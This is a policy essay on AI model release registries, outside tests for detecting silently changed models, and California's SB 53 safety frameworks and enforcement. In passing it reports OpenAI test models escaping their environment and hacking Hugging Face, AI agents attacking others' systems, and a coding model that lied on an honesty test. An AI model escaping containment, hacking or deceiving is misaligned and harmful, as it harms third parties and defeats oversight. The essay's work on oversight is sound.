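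A registry entry needs at least the exact version, the release date and the approval that the release relied on. Readers can use the date to see whether people had the model before the developer listed it. The approval field matters most for revealing a bypassed safety veto. If developers had to fill it in or explain why they left it blank, a claim that the legal department saw no need for a review would be public. OpenAI's general counsel could then have learned of that claim about GPT-4 Turbo without Murati having to ask him.

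People can look up a model in a registry only if they know which model they are using, and Bing's users in India didn't. A registry therefore needs a companion rule requiring every service to show the name and version of the model it uses.

### Registers in China, the EU and two American states

| Register | What it lists | What an entry contains | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's filing list | Generative AI services for the public | Service or model name, company, province, filing date | The internet regulator assesses the service before launch |
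| EU database | High-risk AI systems | Provider, trade name, purpose, market status, countries | Providers fill in their own entries; national authorities can check later |
| New York disclosure statement | Large frontier developers | Business names, addresses, owners of 5% or more | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois disclosure statement | Large frontier developers | Business names, Illinois offices, owners, contacts | The state emergency management agency |

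China comes closest to having a public registry of model releases. Under interim measures in force since August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and file its service with the authorities before offering the public a generative AI service that could sway public opinion. The Cyberspace Administration, the national internet regulator, publishes the filings, which numbered 302 by the end of 2024. Since April 2024, the agency has also told companies to display the model's name and filing number in their products. If the number is missing or isn't on the published list, users can see that the company may have skipped the required process.

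The list has no version numbers, so a reader can't see whether a company has since replaced the model behind a filed name. The state also conducts the assessment, and much of it concerns what the service may say about politics, so an entry is not evidence that the company's own safety committee approved the model.

The EU's AI Act provides for a public database of high-risk systems, though the duty to register, like the Act's logging duties, has yet to take effect. A general model like GPT-4 would not need an entry unless somebody sold it for one of the sensitive uses on the Act's list. A separate article tells the European Commission to publish a list of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which is closer to a registry of model releases but need not include versions, dates or approvals. The Act as adopted in 2024 also has a provision worth copying. If a provider concludes that a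 system is not high-risk even though its use is on the sensitive list, the provider must still register it, so there is a public record of the decision that the strict rules don't apply.

The two American registers start on 1 January 2027. Both cover large frontier developers, companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley, explains that developers in New York's register must renew their statements every two years or when their ownership changes. Illinois requires renewal every year and will publish a list of the developers that have filed, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. In both states, a developer that fails to file can face a penalty of $1,000 a day after a hearing.

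Neither statement mentions models. A company could file an accurate one in January and release ten unreviewed models by December, and the statement would still be accurate. The ownership details might help an investigator a little, since a partner that has invested heavily in a developer is likely to get early access. Release dates appear only in the transparency reports that developers post on their own websites, so searching those reports won't reveal a model that a developer left out.

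### Google's Deep Think update

On 12 February 2026 Google released "a major upgrade" to Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini model uses much more computing on hard questions. According to Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think*, subscribers to its Ultra plan got access at once, and selected researchers and companies got access through the API. The upgraded mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had released in November. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* (2026) gave results for mathematics, code, physics and chemistry, but none for safety.

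Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), the version then in force, committed the company to assess a later version of a model again if it had "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The Midas Project, a watchdog group, asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations for Deep Think. According to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. Google added in a follow-up that it had run additional safety evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch.

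A week after the upgrade, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* described this model as "the upgraded core intelligence" behind the previous week's breakthroughs. Google DeepMind's current product page, *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think*, calls the February version by that new name and lists the same 84.6% score. So for seven days subscribers appear to have used a model that Google had not announced, while Google cited its evaluation of the predecessor.

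Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), reports a full evaluation under Google's safety framework, done mainly in Deep Think mode. The model reached none of the critical capability levels at which Google requires extra protection, though it passed an earlier warning threshold for hacking, as Gemini 3 Pro had. The card doesn't date these tests. If Google finished them before subscribers got the model on 12 February, only the publication was late. Otherwise, subscribers had the model before the review was finished. Nobody outside Google can tell which happened, so the case is a proven failure of disclosure but only a possible bypass.

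Google also argued that it owed no new assessment. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* that, after correcting its first statement, the company said the increased capability did not technically trigger the framework, but that it had tested anyway and would share the results. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, defended Google on broader grounds, arguing that a model's ability now depends on how much computing it uses for each answer, so anyone willing to use enough could already have got similar results from existing models. On this view, the tests should have covered heavy computing use when Gemini 3 Pro came out, and Deep Think only made such use convenient.

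Brown wrote this while people believed that Deep Think still ran on the old model. Gemini 3.1 Pro then scored 77.1% on the same puzzles without Deep Think, which suggests that the new model accounted for about 46 of the 53.5 points gained. On MMMU-Pro, a test of reasoning about images and text, the upgraded Deep Think scored 81.5%, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 81.0%. A company could cite a result like this one to argue that the change was immaterial.

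With a registry, Google would have had to enter a version on 12 February. If it had entered "Gemini 3 Pro", the announcement a week later would have contradicted a dated public record, which is harder to explain away than a spokesperson's email.

### When a changed model counts as new

Developers change their models constantly, and a registry that covered only big launches would miss cases like Deep Think. Google has since revised its own test for when a further critical capability assessment is required. A material gain in capability used to be enough, but under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026), Google must also believe that the gain could undermine its reasons for considering the model's risk acceptable. The framework treats versions whose abilities stem mainly from the same foundational training run as the same model, though Google still promises additional testing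 of new versions. Google can release a model to a small number of trusted testers without the assessment if "the appropriate governance function" accepts the risk.

The second condition is sensible, because a model that gets better at puzzles but is still hopeless at designing pathogens doesn't need a new biological risk review. But it makes the duty depend on what the company believes, so an outsider can no longer point to a benchmark score and call the assessment overdue. The testers' exception would matter in a case like Microsoft's trial in India, because someone has to decide whether a trial is small and its testers are trusted. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary from the research organization GovAI, welcomed the clearer process for deciding when to reassess, but criticized Google for not saying who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams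 disagree.

Other rules have the same weakness. The EU's AI Act counts a change to a system as substantial only if the provider's original assessment did not foresee it and it affects the system's compliance or purpose. The American state laws refer to new or substantially modified models, and the developer first decides whether a modification is substantial.

A registry can avoid much of this argument by separating the duty to list a version from the duty to review it. Listing can follow a mechanical rule. The developer makes a new entry whenever the hash of the weights changes, the safeguards change, or the limit on computing per answer goes up, since a setting can matter as much as the weights if Brown is right. In each entry, the developer records whether the committee reviewed the version, and if not, who decided against a review and why. The developer would still use its judgment about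 whether to review a version, but people could see what it decided.

One objection to public registries is the number of entries. A developer with five models, each updated weekly, would add 260 a year, most of them trivial. Readers could filter out entries marked as minor, but a company hiding something would mark it as minor too, so someone has to check a sample of those. Competitors would also learn how often a company updates its models, though they can already learn much of that.

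### Testing from outside whether a model has changed

A customer who can't see a model's weights can't check them against a hash in a public registry, but can compare answers. A language model picks each token (a word or piece of a word) at random according to probabilities it calculates, so the same prompt can give different answers. How often each answer comes up stays stable, though, and changing the model usually shifts those frequencies.

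Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this into a practical test. A simplified version for an API whose behavior someone recorded last month would go like this:

1. Send a fixed set of prompts again, several times each, so that there is an old batch and a new batch of answers.
2. Measure the similarity of two answers to the same prompt by counting the positions at which they have the same token.
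3. Calculate the gap: average similarity within the old batch, plus average similarity within the new batch, minus twice the average similarity between the batches.
4. Mix the two batches together, split them at random into two new groups, and calculate the gap again. Repeat this a thousand times.
5. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a gap as large as the real one, conclude that the model has changed.

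Suppose two answers from the same batch agree at 12 positions on average, and two from different batches agree at 9. The gap is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. If the model hadn't changed, the two averages would be about equal and the gap would be close to zero.

Such a test can flag a model that hasn't changed or miss one that has. Step 5 sets the false-alarm rate at about 5%. The test's power is how often it catches a changed model. With an average of ten samples per prompt, Gao and colleagues' test had a median power of 77.4% against a range of alterations. When they applied it to 31 commercial services running Meta's Llama models in 2024, 11 gave answers that differed statistically from those of Meta's published weights.

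The 2024 test is expensive to run continuously and poor at detecting small changes to a model. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheaper method for services that reveal the probabilities behind each token. It sends the letter "x", asks for one token back, and compares the average probabilities over time. On 290 slightly altered versions of five open models, the new method scored 0.915 and the 2024 test 0.670, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks on one service for a year would cost $0.14 with the new method and $146 with the 2024 test.

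They then checked 189 services hourly for more than four months and flagged 37 suspected changes. None was on the 19 services run by OpenAI, but one was on GPT-4o as served by Microsoft's Azure. The method can't tell whether a change came from a new model or from new hardware or software. They asked some of the providers what had happened. xAI and Fireworks didn't answer, and Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details. A public registry could have shown whether the models had changed.

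*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to detect changes to a model without seeing its token probabilities, which only 23% of the services the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, revealed. The method searches for prompts at which the model is almost exactly undecided between two tokens. At the minimum randomness setting, most prompts produce the same first token every time, but an undecided prompt produces sometimes one and sometimes the other, and even a tiny change to the weights shifts the balance between them. The monitor sends random prompts three times each, keeps those with more than one answer, and checks later whether their answers still vary in the same way. Finding enough of these prompts took fewer than 1,500 requests on most commercial services. The researchers tried the method on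 131 services, and it costs about a thirtieth as much as earlier text-only methods.

A harder case is a provider that sends only some requests to a different model. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, scores each answer by how surprising it is to the model the provider claims to run. For an answer of *L* tokens,

*z* = Σ(*s* − *H*) / √Σ*σ*²,

where the sums run over the tokens, *s* is the surprise of the token that actually appeared (minus the logarithm of its probability), *H* is the surprise the model would expect at that point, and *σ*² is the variance of that surprise. Honest providers use different settings, such as a higher temperature, which makes a model's choices more random and shifts the scores of all the answers together. The test therefore first picks the temperature that centers the scores on zero. Then it counts the answers that still score above 3,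 and compares the count with what the genuine model produces under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

With 200 requests, a test of whether a provider serves the model it claims to serve wrongly flagged each of the 26 honest services at most 6.9% of the time. When a provider diverted a tenth of requests to another model, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. The other three settings all involved the previous release of the same model. In one of them, the test never detected the diversion of a tenth of requests, and detected the diversion of a quarter only 7% of the time. The test also requires the weights of the claimed model, so an outsider could not have run it on Gemini. Successive releases such as Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro are probably also the hardest kind of pair to tell apart.

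A regulator that tested 189 services every month with a 5% false-alarm rate would wrongly flag about nine unchanged services each time. That is manageable if it can rule most of them out in a few minutes by checking a registry, but unworkable if it has to write to a provider that won't discuss the matter each time. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues set a much stricter threshold to limit false alarms, so they probably missed some real changes.

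Providers could also evade monitoring by recognizing the test prompts and answering them with the old model. A service may also give a false model name from the start. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) found that 187 academic papers had relied on 17 unofficial resellers of access to well-known models. Tests of three of these resellers produced evidence that some were not serving the model they advertised.

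### How well clinical trial registration works

Medicine has had a public registry for much longer. Drug companies used to publish their successful trials and leave the others unpublished, so the United States opened ClinicalTrials.gov in 2000, and a 2007 law required many trials to register and report their results. The detailed rules took effect in January 2017. According to *Assessing compliance to reporting mandates in glioblastoma-related clinical trials*, sponsors have 12 months after collecting the final data on the main outcome to post their results, and the Food and Drug Administration can fine those that don't.

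DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre checked compliance in a 2020 *Lancet* paper. Of 4,209 trials whose results were due, 1,722 (41%) had reported on time and 2,686 (64%) had reported at all. They found no improvement over time and attributed the poor compliance to a lack of enforcement. The FDA had not fined anyone by then. It issued its first formal notice of noncompliance, a step it takes before a fine, in April 2021, more than four years after the rules took effect.

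Researchers could do this count only because the registry is public and each trial has a due date for its results. That is also a reason to include due dates in a model registry, for instance for publishing a safety evaluation.

Coverage matters even more than compliance. Most of the more than 500,000 studies on the site in July 2024 fell outside the legal requirements, according to *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found 1,468 overdue trials in October 2020, of which the American law appeared to cover only four. Four was probably too low, because a federal court had ruled in February 2020 that the law also applied to trials from 2007 to 2017, and the researchers' tracking tool didn't yet reflect this. Still, a developer whose tests with partners didn't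 count as releases would, like those universities, have little legal obligation to report them.

Registry entries can also be wrong. Talebi, Redberg and Ross (2020), in *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications*, compared late-stage trials in leading journals with their registry entries and found at least one discrepancy in 74% of them. Detecting such errors requires a second source, which for AI models would have to be something like the statistical tests or an access log.

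Companies comply best with trial registries when they need the trials for something else. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials* looked at the trials behind newly approved psychiatric and neurological drugs. Before the law applied, 64% had been registered and 10% had posted results. Afterwards, all 41 had done both. The companies were seeking FDA approval, and the FDA already had the trials, so leaving one off the registry would have been foolish. A cloud marketplace that refused to sell unregistered models might have a similar effect, as might a government that refused to buy them. Illinois has a similar rule. From January, a large frontier developer may not operate a frontier model there without a current disclosure statement, but the condition applies to the company's paperwork rather than to the model.

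## Public safety frameworks and transparency reports

Since 1 January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework, which describes how they assess and limit catastrophic risk and decide whether a model is safe to release. They must also publish a transparency report with each new frontier model. Anyone can compare the two documents. If the report doesn't mention a step the developer promised in its framework, someone may have bypassed the review.

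### What SB 53 requires

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to write, implement and comply with a framework and post it on their websites (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The law lists ten topics the framework must cover. Three are important for a safety veto: how the developer reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model, how it determines that a changed model needs a new report, and what internal governance makes people follow these processes.

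The company chooses what to promise under each heading. It doesn't need to have a safety committee or give one a veto. The framework only has to cover catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. If a committee can also block a model for other reasons, such as insulting users, the framework doesn't need to mention it.

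Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must give the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any general restrictions. Large frontier developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and the other steps they took to fulfill the framework. Most already publish a system card or model card, which describes a new model's tests and limits and can serve as the report. Because the report can come out at the same time as the model, outsiders can't rely on it to object before deployment.

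Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. These rules exempt a statement only if it was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, so a false claim that an executive sincerely repeats without checking could still be a violation. The exemption covers only statements, so a company that misreads its framework in good faith and therefore fails to follow it has still broken the law, though its good faith would presumably reduce the fine.

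A company may redact its published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing that information, and keep the removed text for five years. That is long enough to be useful, since the allegation about Microsoft's test in India took three and a half years to come up in court testimony. But SB 53 does not require the company to publish the committee's minutes or keep them for any set period.

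Penalties depend on severity, up to $1 million per violation. Only California's attorney general can sue for them, and only large frontier developers face them, so a smaller frontier developer that publishes no transparency report breaks the law without risking a fine. Gallagher argues that the maximum is too low to deter anyone, because OpenAI's valuation was $730 billion and Anthropic's annual revenue was approaching $20 billion. At that rate, Anthropic would take in $1 million about every 26 minutes. A violation would probably hurt a company more through publicity or the trouble of defending a lawsuit.

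### When skipping the committee breaks the law

A fictional developer writes in its framework: "We deploy no frontier model until the safety committee has approved it in writing." Before SB 53, the company could break this promise at will. Now it must comply with its framework, so deploying a model without the approval exposes it to a fine, even though the law doesn't require a safety committee. An executive who wanted to launch anyway would have several options.

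| What the company does | Position under SB 53 | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| Skips the committee and leaves the approval out of the report | Breach of the framework, and probably an incomplete report | A promised step that the report doesn't mention |
| Skips the committee and reports that it approved | Breach of the framework and a false statement | Nothing wrong |
| Decides that the changes to the model are not substantial and publishes no report | Lawful if the decision is sound under the published criteria | The criteria, and whatever users notice about the model |
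| Describes the release as a partner's evaluation | Probably no report due | Usually nothing |
| Takes the committee out of the framework first | Lawful if it publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days | The change, perhaps after the launch |

The second row, a false claim of approval, is the most worrying for detection. It is the worst violation in the table, and comparing the documents would never reveal it because they match. Somebody who knows what the committee decided has to come forward, as Helen Toner did when she asked for the approvals of three GPT-4 features and found only one.

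The 30-day period in the last row is also a weakness, because a company could amend its framework, release the model the next day and publish the amendment four weeks later. The attorney general could argue that the amended framework can't be the one the law requires the company to follow until it is published. That seems the better reading, but the law doesn't settle the point.

The rule also gives companies a reason to be vague. If a developer names its committee, the form of approval and when approval is due, the attorney general can check those details. A promise of review by "the appropriate governance function", which Google DeepMind makes for its trusted testers, leaves little to check.

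### Would a partner's test count as a deployment?

Under SB 53, a developer deploys a frontier model when it makes the model available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", unless it does so "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model". Some exception of this kind is necessary because outside evaluators need a model before its release. Without it, the developer would have to publish a report on the evaluators' results before they could produce any.

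The difficulty arises with a test like the one Microsoft ran in India. If a partner ran such a test today with a model above the law's computing threshold, the model would be made available twice, first by the developer to the partner and then by the partner to users.

Giving a partner the weights to build a search product is a deployment, because the partner combines the model with other software. The developer would have to publish a report before any user saw the model. If the partner received the weights to test them, the developer would not have to publish one. Microsoft helped to review OpenAI's models and also wanted them for its own products, so it would have received the weights for both purposes, and the duty to report would depend on which was "primary". The companies write the contract that describes the purpose, and they would rather not publish a report early, so they have a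 reason to describe it as testing.

The partner could likewise call its trial with users an evaluation. That argument is weak if the users are searching the web and don't know they are in a test. The exception covers evaluating the model, while a trial in live search mainly evaluates the product, and courts must construe SB 53 liberally to achieve its purposes. But only frontier developers have a duty to publish, and a partner that has never trained a frontier model isn't one. If the developer handed over the model for evaluation and the partner went further than agreed, the developer could say it had never deployed the model, and then nobody would have to publish a report.

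A company can close this gap in its own framework by requiring the committee's approval before anyone outside the company uses a model for any purpose. The duty to comply with the framework would then cover a partner's trial even if the trial did not count as a deployment. A company that wants to keep its partners happy has little reason to adopt this requirement voluntarily.

Developers don't have to publish a transparency report for a model that never leaves the company, although their framework must cover extensive internal use. In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The next month, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, 2026). Its proposal would require developers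 to monitor such models for serious incidents, but wouldn't require anyone to publish a report on a partner's trial.

### Grok Code Fast 1

The clearest mismatch between a framework and a release predates SB 53. In August 2025 Elon Musk's xAI published a framework that ruled out deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on the test.

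xAI's justification was that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher, whose article sets out the Midas Project's findings, answers that losing control of a model is arguably a greater danger when it acts on its own, as coding models increasingly do. One can see why xAI might care less about lying in a tool that mostly completes code. But if it wanted an exception for coding models, it could have written one into the framework a week earlier.

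xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%. Gallagher calls this an "honesty rate", but it is just below the threshold, as the article also says, only if it measures lying. A score so close to the limit might be a coincidence, or xAI might have trained the model until it passed. The number alone can't settle that.

Outsiders could find this mismatch from two published figures, without an inside source. Nobody could have fined xAI for it, because SB 53 took effect four months later. A similar release today would probably break the law if the limit were in the framework SB 53 requires, and the dispute would be about whether the limit covered coding models.

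### GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in early February 2026, and within about a week the Midas Project accused the company of breaking SB 53. The group based its accusation on the model's system card and on OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the policy under which OpenAI rates the risks of its models.

OpenAI rated the model "high" for cybersecurity risk, the first of its models to reach that level. The framework requires special safeguards to stop such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The Midas Project found no sign that OpenAI had put these safeguards in place. According to Gallagher, OpenAI wrote in the card's introduction that it was activating the associated safeguards, but acknowledged on page 29 that its measures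 might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. It admitted that the wording was "ambiguous", but said the extra safeguards were necessary only when a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI had explained this reading in the card. It concluded from indirect tests that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, and said that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the conclusion.

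Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the relevant documents didn't look ambiguous to him. Gallagher reports that Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, who both write about AI safety, agreed. The Midas Project also argued that OpenAI couldn't show that the model lacked autonomy, since OpenAI admitted it had no definitive test and one of its earlier, weaker models had already topped public rankings for completing tasks independently.

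OpenAI may know what it meant by its own rule, so its reading can't be dismissed. But that reading would be much more convincing if OpenAI had published the clarification before it had a model whose compliance depended on it. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 mostly lets a company write its own plan and change it as needed.

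By OpenAI's account, the Safety Advisory Group took part in the review, so this doesn't look like a bypass. It does resemble the GPT-4 Turbo case, which involved an alleged claim that no review was needed. The public learned of that claim only after well over a year. This time OpenAI published its argument that a model didn't need certain safeguards, and critics disputed it within days. The company also said publicly that the model had "completed our full testing and governance process". If that were false, it would be the kind of statement about compliance that SB 53 forbids.

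### The missing risk tiers

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second policy, its Frontier Governance Framework, to meet the legal requirement. The company committed to assessing each new model for four kinds of risk (cyber offense, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and giving the model a tier from one to three for each. The precautions vary by tier.

*OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September contain no tiers. The Midas Project pointed this out in September and accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times in 2026. OpenAI answered that it was "confident" in its compliance and that the older Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages serious risks. According to OpenAI,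 the newer document explains how existing practices match particular legal requirements. OpenAI had rated Astra under the older framework, at the highest level for cyber risk.

Under SB 53, this case is harder for OpenAI to defend than GPT-5.3-Codex. A transparency report must summarize the results of assessments under the framework, so if OpenAI assigned the tiers but didn't publish them, its report seems incomplete. If it never assigned them, it seems not to have followed the framework. OpenAI's best defense is that its ratings under the older policy serve the same purpose. That may work for cyber risk, but according to the Midas Project, the older policy doesn't assess loss of control. Loss of control was a relevant risk because OpenAI's models had escaped their test environment a few months earlier.

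A reader without technical skill could have found the gap by searching each card for the promised headings. The Midas Project's public accusation still came about three months after the first card without tiers, so even commitments that are easy to check may not be checked promptly.

SB 53 doesn't settle how a court should count violations. For the missing tiers, OpenAI would face at most $3 million if each model counts as one violation, or up to $12 million if each missing tier counts separately (4 tiers × 3 models = 12 violations).

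All three accusations came from the same small nonprofit, which shows how little checking is being done. The nonprofit has an interest in finding violations, but this is less of a problem than it would be with an anonymous insider, because most of the evidence is in public documents.

### Why companies keep two frameworks

Anthropic went further than OpenAI in separating its voluntary promises from its legal ones. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, it committed to apply a given safeguard or pause if a model reached a given capability. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, but shortly before the law took effect, it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with it. According to Gallagher, the framework is much thinner than the policy and defines risk tiers without attaching binding precautions. In February 2026, Anthropic also dropped the commitment to pause from its voluntary policy.

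The obvious explanation is that a company can be fined for breaking only the legal document, so it puts as little in it as possible. It may also want to revise its detailed policy often without publishing a legal justification each time, and one legal document can be easier to match to the laws of several places. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, has given a broader reason to be wary of strict commitments. He wrote that the policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he didn't think Anthropic had given in to it. When a finding of danger automatically stops a launch, the people responsible for the finding are under pressure not to make it, and fines would add to that pressure.

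If a company promises committee approval only in its voluntary policy, skipping that approval isn't a failure to comply with its legal framework. Outsiders can still detect the bypass as long as the company keeps publishing results under the voluntary policy, but the attorney general has weaker grounds to act.

SB 53 still partly covers the voluntary policy, because its ban on misleading statements applies to what a developer says about managing catastrophic risk in any document. If a company released a model without approval and then told the public that its committee had approved every release, the attorney general could sue even if only the voluntary policy mentioned the committee. The ban is weaker against a promise that the company made sincerely and later broke, because the statement wasn't false when the company made it.

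Having two frameworks also makes it harder for readers to tell which promises count. In February, the Midas Project treated OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as the binding document, and the dispute was about one sentence in it. By September, the newer framework was binding, but OpenAI answered questions about it by pointing to the Preparedness Framework. However, the missing assessment of loss of control stood out because only the newer framework had a heading for it.

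Legislators could remove most of the confusion by requiring the transparency report to follow the headings of the legal framework, with an entry under each. A skipped assessment or approval would then leave a blank.

### Disclosure without verification

Supporters of SB 53 think disclosure is about as much as a legislature can sensibly require at present. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Gallagher reports that policy analyst Dean Ball likewise sees the law's lack of prescriptive rules as arguably a strength, and would rather have technologists lead than officials. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* praises the law for leaving room to experiment, and predicts that the reports will give legislators the information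 they need to write better rules later.

The information depends on the companies' honesty, though. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* concludes that the law, SB 53, provides "disclosure of intentions" without verified compliance. It scored the law against ten principles and rated none above "partial". It rated accountability "vague" because the law does not require an independent audit. Some of the principles, such as the protection of training data, have little to do with the law's purpose, so the missing audit matters more than the low scores overall. According to Mission Local, an earlier California bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required annual third-party audits.

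*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, takes a position in between. It describes SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving public bodies the power to verify their claims. That description is generous to the current law. The state receives some confidential reports, and the attorney general can sue, but SB 53 gives nobody the right to enter a company and inspect its committee's decisions. The report concludes that California needs stronger ways of evaluating models and must ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

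Gallagher objects that verification wouldn't be enough either. If an auditor asked whether Anthropic had followed its compliance framework, the answer would probably be yes, because Anthropic wrote the framework to be easy to follow. AI has no equivalent of the system in financial reporting, where an independent board overseen by a federal regulator writes the accounting standards, so companies don't set the rules that their auditors apply.

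A rule that companies must publish whether their own safety committee approved a release would need no technical threshold, so it would hardly go out of date. It would also let outsiders check whether a release was approved, when all they can read now is the company's policy. SB 53's supporters are right that a legislature would struggle to write good technical thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and any number it chose might be out of date within a year. But their argument about the pace of technology is much weaker against this kind of rule than against the ones they had in mind.

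Reporting rules can lead to paperwork for its own sake, a risk the Reason Foundation also raises. A company could write "approved by the committee" in every report even if the committee had read nothing. Someone would still have signed a statement that could be shown to be false.

### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have followed California with laws based on safety frameworks and incident reports, and so far all three states use the same thresholds of computing power and revenue. The Reason Foundation had worried that every state would define a frontier model differently, citing an earlier version of New York's bill that also covered cheaper models.

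The main addition for the public documents is another enforcer. New York's law also requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish, Gallagher notes, so New York could act on a skipped approval that California's attorney general had ignored. Illinois adds independent audits, which could check whether published claims are true. The Next Web reports that OpenAI, which opposed California's first attempt at a safety law, has backed both of these stricter laws.

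### Enforcement by December 2026

No fine under SB 53 had become public by early December 2026. When Nolan asked in February about GPT-5.3-Codex, the attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. A group that reports a mismatch may therefore never learn whether the office investigated.

The California Attorney General's Office has been more active since OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face. At the end of September, Attorney General Rob Bonta served a subpoena on OpenAI as part of a formal investigation, and his office said it was monitoring the whole industry's compliance with California law (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November.

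The title page of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which are older and broader than SB 53. Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and "failed to comply with its own internal policies". So California may be able to act on a broken promise wherever the company made it, which would make it less useful for a company to keep its legally required framework thin and put the detail in a voluntary one. The older laws also let the attorney general ask for an injunction, while SB 53 provides only for a fine. The court has yet to decide any of this. OpenAI says it published technical reports, notified the affected organizations and strengthened its safeguards, according to *California v. OpenAI* on the compliance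 blog Digital Compliance Bureau.

The complaint also shows how hard it is to get unpublished records from a company. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports Bonta's allegation that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If that is accurate, an investigator seeking the approvals behind a release could face the same resistance, and would be better off if the company had been required to publish them.

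Private groups can't sue for SB 53's penalties, but some have sued under the older unfair competition law. In November, Public Citizen and three other organizations asked a San Francisco court for an injunction against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) focuses on AI agents that attacked other people's systems.

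In September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans that revive parts of the bill he vetoed, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). In November his office announced next steps toward mandatory safety standards and oversight.

### Federal pre-emption

A federal law could override all of these requirements, and SB 53 includes a clause saying that it doesn't apply where federal law pre-empts it. SB 53 also doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency, so a developer working closely with the government might have a reason to publish less.

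Attempts to pre-empt state AI laws have continued for more than a year. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported that Republicans in Congress were again circulating language in November 2025 to stop states from enforcing their AI laws. In March 2026, according to Gallagher, the White House recommended legislation that would pre-empt state laws without requiring safety frameworks or independent verification at the federal level. If Congress passed it, the documents that revealed the missing tiers would become voluntary again.

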